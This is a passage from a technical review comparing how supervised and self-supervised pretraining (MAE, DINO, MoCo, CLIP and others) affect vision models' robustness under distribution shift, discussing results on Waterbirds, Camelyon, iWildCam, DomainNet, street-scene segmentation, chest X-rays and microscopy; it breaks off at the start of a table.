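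Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, studied such changes across 26 ResNet-50 and ViT-B models pretrained on ImageNet-1k without labels. They ranked the models on ImageNet using nearest neighbours, a linear probe, full fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on 10% or 1% of the labels. They then compared these rankings with those on eleven other datasets using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

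Nearest neighbours and linear probes ranked the features in almost the same order on ImageNet (correlation 0.99), provided that the features were standardised first. Full fine-tuning agreed least with the other tests and poorly predicted how the frozen features would rank on other datasets. The nearest-neighbour ranking on datasets with new categories had a correlation of 0.96 with the nearest-neighbour ranking on ImageNet, but only 0.62 with the fine-tuning ranking on ImageNet.

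More surprisingly, full fine-tuning on ImageNet didn't predict full fine-tuning on other datasets very well either. The correlation was 0.73 for new categories and 0.61 for ImageNet's categories in other styles, such as drawings. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the ImageNet labels was a better predictor. Marks and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the other datasets are small, so fine-tuning on them takes about as many training steps as fine-tuning on a tenth of ImageNet. In all the tests, rankings were less stable when the style changed than when the categories changed, which is a reason for caution about using ordinary ImageNet accuracy to predict results on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch.

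These correlations concern accuracy, not robustness to shift. None of the 26 models had supervised pretraining, and the classifiers for the other datasets learn from those datasets' own labels, much like the refitted heads on the tumour slides. The study therefore can't show whether supervised features are more or less robust, but it does show that a ranking from one protocol may not hold under another.

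The protocol also standardises the features, subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that features with a large range don't dominate. Marks and colleagues found that this made no difference to DINO but greatly improved several other models, especially those trained by masked modelling. The nearest-neighbour test on distorted images instead scaled each image's feature list to length one, so some of MAE's poor accuracy there could come from how the classifier measured similarity.

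A common explanation for MAE's large gap between linear-probe and fine-tuned accuracy is that masked modelling produces useful features that a linear boundary can't separate. Marks and colleagues argue that the architecture explains more of the gap than the pretraining objective does. DINO and MoCo v3 both exist as ResNets and as transformers, and for both methods the transformer does better after fine-tuning than its linear-probe accuracy would predict, while the ResNet does worse. This is good evidence that transformers contribute to the gap, but the study has no masked ResNet that could show how much the objective adds. The paper also cites Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that the objective mattered more than the architecture for robustness to changes such as background and pose.

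In *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test, keeping the architecture fixed and changing only the classifier. They used four frozen ViT-B networks to grade emeralds by their visible flaws. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a stone of a given grade receives a higher score for that grade than a stone of another grade, which is 0.5 for guessing. The classifiers were logistic regression, which is linear, and two methods that combine many decision trees and can draw more complicated boundaries.

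| Features | Logistic regression | XGBoost (trees) | Random forest (trees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.768 | 0.604 | 0.713 |
| SigLIP2 (images matched with captions) | 0.735 | 0.706 | 0.596 |
| MAE | 0.636 | 0.713 | 0.603 |
| DINOv3 | 0.625 | 0.470 | 0.497 |
| Random numbers | 0.474 | 0.689 | 0.403 |

The table gives little support to the idea that MAE's features need a nonlinear classifier. MAE rises from third place with logistic regression to first with XGBoost, but random numbers, which contain no information about the emeralds, score almost as high with XGBoost (0.689, last row). With only 37 emeralds in the dataset, a flexible classifier can score well by luck. With random forests, MAE's AUC is lower than with logistic regression, and supervised features are clearly better.

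Hackett and colleagues also used an image editor to add dark flaws to photographs of 21 clean stones, which should lead a good grader to lower their grades. Logistic regression downgraded eight stones when given SigLIP2 features, four with supervised features, one with DINOv3 features and none with MAE features. The MAE result agrees with its weak linear results, but the four networks learned from different image collections, so the differences may not come from their pretraining objectives.

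The last change of protocol concerns when the labels enter training. Munia, Nayla and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, compared ordinary pretraining followed by a linear classifier with joint training, which minimises the label-free loss and the label loss together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label-free}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$$

The paper calls the first approach "pretrain–finetuning", but in its classification experiments the encoder stays frozen and only the linear layer learns from labels. These experiments therefore compare features learned with and without labels.

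On CIFAR-10, joint training raised MAE's accuracy from 59.2% to 83.4%. With mild noise in both the training and test images, it raised accuracy from 57.2% to 78.6%. Ranking the two networks by relative drop would again put the less accurate one first, because the jointly trained network lost a larger share of its accuracy to noise but was still 21 points more accurate on the noisy images.

SimCLR showed the opposite pattern on a real shift. Munia and colleagues trained classifiers on CrisisMMD, a set of photographs posted on Twitter during natural disasters, and tested them on DMD, a separate set of social-media images of damage. With 10% of the labels, frozen SimCLR features reached 80.4% on DMD, while joint training reached 67.7%. The CrisisMMD labels may have drawn the features towards cues that didn't carry over to DMD, which would resemble the distortion that full fine-tuning can cause.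 Two simpler label-free tasks, recolouring grey images and predicting how far an image has been rotated, gained slightly from joint training when all the labels were available.

MAE was probably at a disadvantage in these experiments because all eight methods used a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, whereas MAE was designed for transformers that can skip the hidden patches. Its 59.2% on CIFAR-10 is far below the 77.1% from nearest-neighbour classification on the features of an ImageNet-pretrained MAE transformer. The SimCLR results are more likely to apply to the method as people normally use it, because SimCLR was designed with ResNets.

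## Does the best objective depend on the kind of domain shift?

The best objective seems to depend more on the kind of image than on the kind of shift. Among vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1k, MAE does best on satellite images and tissue slides, MoCo on birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds, and supervised pretraining on camera-trap photographs of animals. These results come from one large experiment, and some change with the architecture, the training algorithm or the number of labels.

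### Three objectives on five tasks

Liu and colleagues fully fine-tuned seven pretrained networks on DomainNet and four WILDS tasks. Five were pretrained on ImageNet-1k: three ViT-Bs, using MoCo, MAE and labels respectively, and two ResNet-50s, using MoCo and labels respectively. The other two, a ViT-B and a ResNet-50, were pretrained on ImageNet-21k with labels. The researchers trained each network with five algorithms, with five runs per WILDS task and three for each of DomainNet's six held-out domains, for a total of 1,330 trained models.

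The table gives the results for the ImageNet-1k ViT-Bs under ordinary training with augmentation. The number after ± is the standard deviation between runs.

| Task | What changes in the test | Score | MoCo | MAE | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background may not match the bird | Accuracy in the worst group | 84.7 ± 1.3 | 81.7 ± 2.0 | 76.3 ± 2.4 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Some regions had few training images | Accuracy in the worst region | 36.2 ± 1.4 | 39.1 ± 0.5 | 34.5 ± 0.8 |
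| Camelyon (tissue slides) | New hospital | Accuracy | 89.9 ± 2.1 | 93.7 ± 0.7 | 90.1 ± 1.2 |
| iWildCam (camera traps) | New camera locations | Macro F1 | 34.0 ± 0.5 | 28.4 ± 2.0 | 38.9 ± 0.7 |
| DomainNet | New image style | Accuracy, averaged over six styles | 47.5 ± 0.1 | 43.6 ± 0.2 | 47.7 ± 0.1 |

Most of these gaps are too large to be explained by random variation between fine-tuning runs. The standard error of the difference between two five-run averages is $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/5}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations across runs. On Camelyon, MAE leads supervised pretraining by 3.6 points, with a standard error of 0.6. MoCo and supervised pretraining are level on Camelyon, and their difference of 0.2 points on DomainNet is too small to matter. MoCo's lead over MAE on Waterbirds and its lead over supervised pretraining on FMoW are less certain, at between two and three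 standard errors. The other gaps are nearly four standard errors or more.

The standard deviations cover only the randomness of fine-tuning, because every run of a given network starts from the same pretrained weights. An MAE network pretrained from a different random start might score differently. For the WILDS tasks, Liu and colleagues also used labelled images from another shifted source, which for Camelyon is a fourth hospital, to choose settings such as the learning rate. A laboratory without such images might choose worse settings.

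On Waterbirds, the ranking reverses if models are compared by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, where 95% of the birds appear on the expected background. The supervised ViT-B has the highest average accuracy at 94.7%, followed by MAE at 92.8% and MoCo at 90.1%. The supervised network is therefore the most accurate of the three when backgrounds are as predictable as in training, but the least accurate on birds that appear on the unexpected background.

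MAE's lead on FMoW partly reflects higher overall accuracy. It averages 58.1% across all regions, compared with 56.4% for supervised pretraining and 55.8% for MoCo. Its advantage over supervised pretraining grows from 1.7 points on average to 4.6 in the worst region, so its accuracy also drops less than that of supervised pretraining where training images are scarce.

### Is it the shift or the image?

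The kind of domain shift does not predict how the objectives rank on Camelyon, iWildCam and FMoW. Camelyon and iWildCam both test the network on images from places absent from the training data, but MAE beats supervised pretraining by 3.6 points on Camelyon and trails it by 10.5 on iWildCam. FMoW has a different kind of shift, in which some regions are rare in the training data rather than absent. Its ranking still resembles Camelyon's, with MAE clearly first.

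Liu and colleagues explain these results by the content of the images. They argue that predicting hidden patches suits dense images, such as tissue slides and satellite pictures, which have no dominant object. A camera-trap photograph or a DomainNet drawing usually has one main object, and they argue that a network then benefits from the high-level features it learns from labels. They recommend MAE for dense images, and supervised pretraining with as much data as possible for recognising objects.

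The ViT-B results mostly fit this account. Under all five training algorithms, MAE is the best of the three ImageNet-1k ViT-Bs on FMoW and Camelyon, and supervised pretraining is the best on iWildCam. Supervised pretraining also beats MoCo on DomainNet under all five, but by one point or less under three of them.

The ResNet-50 results contradict the part about labels. The next table shows MoCo's lead over supervised pretraining on each architecture, again with ImageNet-1k and ordinary augmentation. Negative numbers mean supervised pretraining is better.

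| Task | MoCo's lead with ViT-B | MoCo's lead with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 8.4 | 1.8 |
| FMoW | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Camelyon | −0.2 | 5.4 |
| iWildCam | −4.9 | 2.3 |
| DomainNet | −0.2 | 3.3 |

With a ResNet-50, MoCo does better than supervised pretraining on all five tasks, including the two with a dominant object, which should favour supervised pretraining. It leads in all 25 combinations of task and training algorithm, although several leads are smaller than the variation between runs. Some of the Camelyon results are doubtful because three supervised networks have exactly the same average and standard deviation under two different algorithms, which looks like a copying error.

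On iWildCam, MoCo scores about the same with either architecture (34.0 and 34.5), while the supervised score falls from 38.9 with ViT-B to 32.2 with ResNet-50. This suggests that the supervised ViT-B's advantage doesn't come from labels suiting camera-trap photographs in general, since they should then help a ResNet-50 too. One possible explanation is a strong training recipe, as Liu and colleagues took the ViT-B weights from work by Steiner and colleagues on augmentation and regularisation for vision transformers. A similar difference in recipe accounted for up to six points on ImageNet-R.

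Waterbirds doesn't fit easily either, because the supervised ViT-B comes last even though each picture shows one bird. Liu and colleagues explain this separately, suggesting that features learned from labels are less robust to misleading correlations. They may be right, but then the content of the image is not enough to decide which objective to use.

The supervised advantage on animals could also have a simpler cause. ImageNet's classes include many animals and everyday objects, so a network with supervised pretraining has already learned to separate classes like those in iWildCam and DomainNet, but has learned nothing similar about tumours or land use. The two explanations predict much the same results on these tasks. Testing on photographs of single objects that ImageNet lacks, such as machine parts, would help to distinguish the explanations.

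For dense images, the comparison supports MAE specifically, not pretraining without labels in general. MoCo is no better than supervised pretraining on Camelyon and only slightly better on FMoW. DINO wasn't among the seven networks and might have beaten MAE. *Scaling Channel-Adaptive Self-Supervised Learning* (De Lorenci, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Wang and colleagues (2022) in which DINO did better than MAE on satellite benchmarks.

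### How much does the training algorithm change?

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the fine-tuning images. Liu and colleagues' four alternatives are mixup, which trains on blends of two images, and three methods that use group information, such as the type of bird and background, or the hospital.

GroupMix is a version of mixup that gives more weight to images from small groups. A group of $n_j$ training images gets a weight proportional to $\exp(C/\sqrt{n_j})$, where *C* is a tunable setting. With *C* = 10, an image from the group of 56 waterbirds on land gets about 3.2 times the weight of an image from the group of 3,498 landbirds on land.

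GroupDRO shifts the weight towards whichever groups the network currently gets wrong. After each step, it multiplies group *j*'s weight $q_j$ according to that group's average loss $\ell_j$:

$$q_j\leftarrow q_j\exp(0.01\,\ell_j)$$

Suppose one group has a loss of 2.0 and another has a loss of 0.1. If the losses stayed the same for 100 steps, the first group's weight relative to the second's would grow by a factor of $e^{1.9}$, or about 6.7. The network could then reduce the total loss most by improving on the first group.

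CORAL penalizes the network when features from different groups have different averages or covariances. This discourages the network from encoding, for example, which hospital a slide came from.

On Waterbirds, the choice among these algorithms can remove the effect of the pretraining objective. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the ViT-Bs.

| Training algorithm | MoCo | MAE | Supervised | Supervised, ImageNet-21k |
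|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with augmentation | 84.7% | 81.7% | 76.3% | 88.5% |
| Mixup | 83.5% | 80.3% | 79.5% | 88.2% |
| GroupMix | 85.8% | 82.2% | 84.1% | 91.5% |
| GroupDRO | 86.7% | 87.4% | 87.0% | 92.6% |
| CORAL | 83.3% | 80.0% | 81.4% | 86.5% |

MoCo's lead of 8.4 points over supervised pretraining shrinks to 1.7 under GroupMix and disappears under GroupDRO, where all three ImageNet-1k networks are within a point of each other. The supervised network can therefore learn to classify the rare combinations about as well as the other two networks. It relies more on the background only when the training loss does not penalize this. Even the first row includes some protection against relying on the background, because Liu and colleagues filled each batch with equal numbers of images from all four groups.

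GroupDRO requires a group label for every training image, and the choice of pretraining matters more for the many real datasets that lack these labels. GroupDRO also did much worse than ordinary training on iWildCam, whose images fall into 323 groups by camera location. Macro F1, averaged over the seven networks, fell from 35.4 to 18.0. The ranking of the three ViT-Bs stayed the same, with supervised pretraining at 20.5, MoCo at 13.5 and MAE at 9.2.

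On Camelyon, augmentation made a larger difference than any change of objective. The benchmark's usual network, a DenseNet-121, scored 70.8% at the new hospital with ordinary training, 82.0% with augmentation and 91.8% with mixup. Among ViT-Bs that already use augmentation, scores differ by at most 3.8 points across the three objectives.

### What does ImageNet-21k add?

ImageNet-21k has about 11 times as many images as ImageNet-1k and about 22 times as many classes. Liu and colleagues could test it only with labels, since the MoCo and MAE networks had all learned from ImageNet-1k. These are the supervised results under ordinary training with augmentation:

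| Task | ViT-B, 1k | ViT-B, 21k | Gain | ResNet-50, 1k | ResNet-50, 21k | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.3 | 88.5 | 12.2 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 2.2 |
| FMoW | 34.5 | 37.9 | 3.4 | 34.9 | 37.2 | 2.3 |
| Camelyon | 90.1 | 93.9 | 3.8 | 85.5 | 93.7 | 8.2 |
| iWildCam | 38.9 | 39.0 | 0.1 | 32.2 | 40.9 | 8.7 |
| DomainNet | 47.7 | 47.4 | −0.3 | 40.9 | 49.8 | 8.9 |

For the ViT-B, the larger dataset adds 12 points on Waterbirds and almost nothing on iWildCam or DomainNet. The ResNet-50 shows nearly the opposite pattern, with gains of almost nine points on both iWildCam and DomainNet and its smallest gains on Waterbirds and FMoW. The larger gains show that the extra images and classes contain something useful for recognising animals and objects in new styles.

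Liu and colleagues conclude that a vision transformer makes better use of ImageNet-1k's labels, so ImageNet-21k adds less. Different training recipes could also explain the difference. The two ViT-Bs come from one research project and the ImageNet-21k ResNet-50 from another, so the ResNet-50's gains combine the effects of more data and a different recipe.

The large gain on Waterbirds is easier to trust. It shrinks with GroupDRO, a training algorithm that already protects the small groups, but is still 5.6 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that finer labels help the network tell the bird from its surroundings. A network trained to separate thousands of similar classes is more likely to use the details of the object. Their experiment can't confirm this, because ImageNet-21k has more images as well as finer labels.

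Whether the model gains on DomainNet and iWildCam depends on the algorithm. With CORAL, the ImageNet-21k ViT-B gains 4.1 points on DomainNet, reaching 52.1%, the best result on that dataset, but loses 5.5 points on iWildCam.

On dense images, MAE matches the supervised ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, with far fewer pretraining images and no pretraining labels. Under ordinary training, MAE scores 39.1% on FMoW, against 37.9% for the supervised network, and 93.7% on Camelyon, against 93.9%. This result is the strongest support for the recommendation to use MAE on dense images, although it also shows that a supervised network can reach the same level with enough labelled data.

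### Do the rankings hold with few labels?

In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues tested what happens when labels are scarce. They froze the pretrained networks and trained only a classifier on a small part of the training data. On iWildCam they used about 1,400, 13,000 and 26,000 of the roughly 130,000 images, and on Camelyon 3,000, 15,000 and 30,000 of about 302,000. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over classes and then over the three amounts of data.

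| Frozen ViT-B | iWildCam, familiar cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | Camelyon, familiar hospitals | Camelyon, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet-1k | 22.3 | 18.6 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | 16.8 | 16.9 | 85.2 | 81.1 |
| MSN, ImageNet-1k | 24.8 | 19.7 | 86.4 | 78.8 |
| DINO, ImageNet-1k | 27.4 | 19.8 | 86.9 | 84.3 |
| CLIP, image–caption pairs | 23.8 | 19.1 | 84.9 | 77.3 |

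DINO has the highest accuracy in every column. In familiar places, it leads the supervised ImageNet-1k network by about five points on iWildCam and three and a half on Camelyon, but at new cameras and the new hospital it leads by only about one point. DINO therefore learns more from a few labels, but loses most of that advantage when the place changes. The one-point lead is also weak evidence, because Singh and colleagues found that results for their best robustness methods varied by up to two points between runs.

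The iWildCam result contradicts a general rule that labels are better for photographs of animals. Supervised pretraining was far ahead of MoCo and MAE in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but slightly behind DINO and MSN in Singh and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments differ in almost everything except the images: the label-free objectives, the supervised network (DeiT in the second), the number of labels, the score and whether the pretrained weights change. Singh and colleagues tested neither MoCo nor MAE, so their result doesn't show that those two would do well with few labels.

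Label-free objectives also differ more from one another than DINO does from supervised pretraining. On data from the new hospital, DINO leads MSN by 5.5 points with a ViT-B and by 9.4 points with a ViT-S, which is about a quarter of the size. With DINO, the ViT-S reaches 85.1%, slightly more than the ViT-B.

With frozen features and few labels, the network trained on ImageNet-21k does worse in new places than the one trained on ImageNet-1k, by 1.7 points on iWildCam and 2.2 on Camelyon. It loses the advantage it had on Camelyon in the fully fine-tuned comparison. The two supervised networks come from different research groups, so differences in their training recipes may again contribute to the gap.

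Effective robustness is a useful measure for only one of the two datasets, because Singh and colleagues' baseline curve fits iWildCam well (*r*² = 0.96) but Camelyon poorly (*r*² = 0.50). On Camelyon, a network's accuracy at familiar hospitals poorly predicts its accuracy at a new one, so it is hard to judge whether any network does better there than expected.

### From synthetic to real streets

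Panoptic segmentation of street scenes tests networks on images with many objects. The network assigns every pixel to a class and separates individual objects, so two adjacent cars count as two. The score, panoptic quality (PQ), combines how well the predicted regions match the true ones with how many of the true regions the network finds.

*MC-PanDA++* (Martinović, Šarić and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on labelled computer-generated images of streets from the Synthia dataset and tested them on photographs of European streets from Cityscapes. The networks also received unlabelled Cityscapes photographs during training. A slowly updated teacher network predicted labels for these photographs, and the student network learned from the teacher's confident predictions. This setting is easier than most in this literature because the network sees unlabelled images from the new domain during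 training.

Martinović and colleagues used the same method and a ViT-B each time, changing only the pretrained weights. Averaged over three runs, DINO on ImageNet-1k scored 4.2 PQ points higher than supervised pretraining on ImageNet-1k and 2.5 points higher than supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k. The first comparison also holds the pretraining images fixed, so it is good evidence for DINO on this task, although the supervised recipe could account for part of the gap.

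In a second experiment, the networks learned from labelled source images without seeing the new domain. On four pairs of datasets, MAE did worse than DINOv2, DINOv3, Franca (another self-distillation model) and SigLIP2, which learned from images and captions. DINOv2 was the strongest overall. But He and colleagues pretrained MAE only on ImageNet-1k, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from far larger collections. These two models also predict hidden patches, so the comparison doesn't test self-distillation against masked modelling.

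Martinović and colleagues conclude that reconstruction alone gives less robust features in their setting. This is possible, but the pretraining data differed too much to confirm it. Still, MAE's result counts somewhat against the idea that masked modelling suits any image without a dominant object. A street scene has dozens of objects, but telling a bus from a lorry requires a kind of recognition that grading tissue may not.

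The benefit of better pretrained weights also depends on the adaptation method. The next table compares a DINOv2 ViT-B with a supervised Swin-B, a different kind of vision transformer. Vistas is a set of street photographs from around the world.

| Training on Synthia | Cityscapes, supervised | Cityscapes, DINOv2 | Vistas, supervised | Vistas, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled synthetic images only | 30.8 | 36.0 | 25.2 | 33.7 |
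| With plain teacher–student training | 39.6 | 39.7 | 32.2 | 33.6 |
| With the full MC-PanDA method | 47.4 | 48.5 | 38.7 | 44.2 |

Without images from the new domain, DINOv2 leads by 5.2 points on Cityscapes. Its lead is only 0.1 points after plain teacher–student training on unlabelled images from that domain, and 1.1 points with the full method. These images can apparently replace much of the benefit of better pretraining, although DINOv2 keeps a clear lead on Vistas. The architectures and pretraining data also differ, so none of these gaps measures the effect of the objective alone.

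Changing the labelled training images had a larger effect than switching from supervised pretraining to DINO. When Martinović and colleagues replaced Synthia with UrbanSyn, a more realistic set of synthetic street images, the DINOv2 network gained 11.3 points on Cityscapes.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

In chest X-rays, supervised networks appear to transfer better between hospitals, but the comparison mixes the effects of pretraining and adaptation. In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) trained classifiers for 14 diseases and findings on 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere, including Vietnam and Stanford. They wanted to predict, without using any images from the new hospitals, which of 44 networks would do well there.

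The prediction relies on pairs of X-rays. Let SV be the average squared difference between a network's outputs for two X-rays of the same patient, and AV the same average for X-rays of different patients. The score is

$$\mathrm{STAMP}=1-\frac{\mathrm{SV}}{\mathrm{AV}}$$

If SV is 0.02 and AV is 0.10, the score is 0.8. A high score means that the outputs vary much less between one patient's visits than between patients. On three of the four external datasets, the rank correlation between this score and diagnostic performance was about 0.85. Performance on NIH's own X-rays predicted the ranking about equally well, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.89, so the networks that did well on external datasets were mostly those that did well on NIH's.

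The 31 supervised networks averaged a STAMP score of 0.786, against 0.717 for five networks in the self-supervised group, and the two groups' scores did not overlap. Mahbub and Biswas call the pretraining objective the main influence. They support this with a comparison of ViT-Bs, including supervised networks, MoCo v3, MAE, DINO and CLIP. There, the STAMP ranking exactly matched the ranking by performance on the Vietnamese X-rays, with the supervised networks first.

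But Mahbub and Biswas fully fine-tuned the supervised networks on the NIH X-rays and kept the self-supervised ones frozen. A frozen network can't adjust its features to X-rays, and MAE in particular depends on fine-tuning. Using the same architecture doesn't remove this problem, so the experiment can't show that supervised pretraining transfers better.

The result for RAD-DINO, one network in the study, suggests that the pretraining images matter at least as much as the labels. Its backbone learned from radiology images without labels and stayed frozen while a linear classifier was trained on NIH labels. Its STAMP score is still 0.775, within the supervised range of 0.754 to 0.805. A fair test would fine-tune DINO, MoCo and MAE on the NIH X-rays in the same way as the supervised networks.

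### Microscope images with different channels

De Lorenci and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for fluorescence microscopy, where networks pretrained without labels do better. Biologists stain different parts of a cell and record each stain as a separate channel. One laboratory may record the nucleus and two proteins, while another records five other structures. A network built for three colour channels can't process both kinds of image without changes.

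Their method, DINO-BoC ("bag of channels"), treats each channel as a separate grey image. During pretraining, a ViT-L receives one randomly chosen channel at a time and learns with DINOv2's losses. To represent a complete image, the network processes each channel separately and concatenates the features. It can therefore handle combinations of stains not seen in training, but it can't directly learn how two channels relate, such as whether a protein lies inside the nucleus.

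CHAMMI, a benchmark for networks that handle images with varying channels, includes tasks that match the training data and tasks that don't. De Lorenci and colleagues use it to compare DINO-BoC with the best supervised methods for such images. They report state-of-the-art results for DINO-BoC across their microscopy benchmarks, including on tasks outside the training distribution and on new combinations of channels.

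De Lorenci and colleagues pretrained DINO-BoC on images from five sources, one of which contributes 839,612 single-cell images. They describe the pretraining sets of earlier supervised and self-supervised studies as comparatively small. DINO-BoC also differs from the supervised methods in treating channels separately, so its advantage could come from the amount of data, the treatment of channels or the objective.

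In microscopy, the objective and the amount of data are hard to separate, even in principle. Labels are inconsistent across datasets and often missing, so a supervised network can't easily learn from all five sources together, whereas DINOv2's losses need no labels and can use every image. That is a practical reason to prefer them, even if supervised training would give equally robust features on a collection with complete labels.

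## How much of the difference comes from the pretraining data?

Much of the robustness that public models show on drawings and sketches comes from their pretraining data. In one comparison that kept the objective and architecture fixed, pretraining on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 11.5 points. But more data adds almost nothing on ImageNet-V2 beyond what higher ordinary accuracy predicts, and it does little to counter biases in the images used for fine-tuning.

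### Public models differ in both data and objective

Goyal and colleagues describe SEER, their network trained with SwAV, as more robust than supervised networks or networks trained on datasets such as ImageNet. They trained SEER on a billion public Instagram images, chosen at random and unfiltered. A sample of ten million of these images came from 192 countries. The largest version of SEER is a convolutional network with 10 billion parameters, about 16 times as many as ViT-H.

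SEER differs from a supervised ImageNet network in its objective, the number of training images, the kind of images and the size of the network. A SwAV network trained on ImageNet has the same objective as SEER but still differs in the other three respects. The effects of size and data are hard to separate because a small network may be unable to make use of so many images. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which a network with a billion parameters stopped improving after 32 million images.

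The kind of image in the pretraining data matters most for ImageNet-R. Since Instagram contains renditions, a high score on that test set would be weak evidence about the effect of SwAV's loss. The network with the most similar pretraining data is by Mahajan and colleagues (2018), and it was trained to predict hashtags on about a billion Instagram images.

The table shows how much the amount of pretraining data varies between well-known models.

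| Model | Pretraining data | Images | Multiple of ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, DINO, MoCo v3 | ImageNet-1k without labels | 1.28 million | 1 |
| Larger supervised networks | ImageNet-21k with labels | 14.2 million | 11 |
| DINOv2 | Curated images without labels | 142 million | 111 |
| CLIP, original | Images with captions | 400 million | 312 |
| SEER | Random Instagram images without labels | 1 billion | 781 |
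| CLIP, LAION-2B version | Images with captions | 2.32 billion | 1,811 |

Of the models in this table, the original CLIP is the closest to DINOv2 in the amount of pretraining data, with about three times as many images. An MAE network pretrained on ImageNet-1k used less than 1% as many images as DINOv2. CLIP is also a fairer comparison than MAE for DINOv3. Comparing DINOv2 with the original DINO doesn't isolate the effect of data either, because their objectives differ too.

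### Do label-free models lead when the data is equal?

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri et al., 2023) compared public pretrained networks in more than 1,500 training runs. To combine results from different tests, the study converted every score *x* into a z-score, (*x* − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the networks' scores in that test. A z-score of 1 means one standard deviation better than average.

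ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and SwinV2-B, a transformer that processes an image in local windows, performed best on classification under distribution shift. Both were pretrained with supervision on ImageNet-21k. A CLIP ViT-B pretrained on LAION-2B came third. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that supervised networks lead because many of them learned from larger datasets, and that networks pretrained without labels do better than supervised ones on classification when the datasets are of similar size.

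Their evidence for the second claim is weak. They averaged the z-scores of the best three networks in each group, which gave 1.271 for supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k, 0.419 for label-free pretraining and 0.287 for supervised pretraining on ImageNet-1k. But they counted CLIP as label-free, and its ViT-B must be one of the three networks in the label-free average because it ranked third overall. CLIP learned from about 1,800 times as many images as ImageNet-1k contains.

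A better test compares networks with the same architecture and the same pretraining images. The classification results allow this for only two architectures, ResNet-50 and ViT-B. The table below gives accuracies in per cent. VICReg is a view-matching method that prevents collapse by controlling the variance and covariance of the features. VisDA trains a classifier on computer-rendered objects and tests it on photographs.

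| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 80.4 | 10.0 | 68.8 | 40.3 | 29.6 | 47.8 |
| ResNet-50, VICReg | 78.8 | 10.3 | 67.6 | 40.0 | 28.6 | 44.2 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 79.1 | 10.1 | 67.6 | 39.7 | 28.4 | – |
| ViT-B, supervised | 79.2 | 14.9 | 66.5 | 38.0 | 28.0 | 63.6 |
| ViT-B, MAE | 83.4 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 48.8 | 34.8 | 48.9 |
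| ViT-B, DINO | 83.4 | 35.3 | 72.7 | 49.2 | 36.5 | 60.0 |
| ViT-B, supervised on ImageNet-21k | 84.5 | 43.2 | 74.0 | 56.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |

The table omits MoCo v3 because the ImageNet-R accuracy listed for its ViT-B is doubtful. That figure, 34.9%, is about 14 points below what Bachmann and colleagues found for the same method. It is also lower than the ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, whereas every other ImageNet-1k network scores at least ten points higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-Sketch.

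With a ResNet-50, supervised pretraining is slightly ahead on every dataset except ImageNet-A. There, VICReg classifies about 20 more of the 7,500 images correctly than supervised pretraining does, and DINO about eight more.

The MAE and DINO versions of ViT-B outscore the supervised ImageNet-1k version by 20 points or more on ImageNet-A and by about 11 on ImageNet-R. But that supervised network reaches only 79.2% on ImageNet itself, about three points less than the one He et al. trained. Compared with this stronger baseline, DINO and MAE would still lead by eight or nine points on ImageNet-A, but the differences on ImageNet-R and on sketches would all be under one point. The claim that networks pretrained without labels lead at equal data scale therefore depends on one architecture and one weak baseline.

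The VisDA results favour supervised pretraining, but the comparison may be unfair to some networks. Goldblum and colleagues used the same learning rate for all of them, although they found elsewhere that CLIP's best learning rate was a tenth of MAE's. The CLIP ResNet-50 scored 22.0% on VisDA, the same as a ResNet-50 with random starting weights, which suggests that the CLIP network's fine-tuning failed.

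Group averages are also misleading for object detection. Networks learn to find cars in about 10,000 scenes from a video game and are then tested on street photographs. The score is average precision, which counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps enough with the true one. The best supervised ImageNet-1k networks have an average z-score of 0.923, and the best label-free ones 0.414. Within each architecture, however, DINO beats supervised pretraining after full fine-tuning, by 43.0 to 33.7 with ViT-S, 41.7 to 38.2 with ViT-B and 50.0 to 46.5 with ResNet-50.

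The supervised group leads because it includes ConvNeXt and SwinV2, which do better than plain vision transformers here. Goldblum and colleagues also list a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21k without labels, which would be directly comparable to the best supervised network, but they don't include it in their results for distribution shift.

### What more images add under one objective

The two supervised ConvNeXt-B networks share an architecture and an objective, so comparing them gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of data. The last column estimates how much each score would rise from higher ImageNet accuracy alone. It uses Recht and colleagues' slope of 1.11 for ImageNet-V2, the minimum slope of eight for ImageNet-A, and the rough slopes of 2.4 and 1.9 calculated earlier for renditions and sketches.

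| Test set | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k | Gain | Gain predicted from ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.9 | 85.9 | 2.0 | – |
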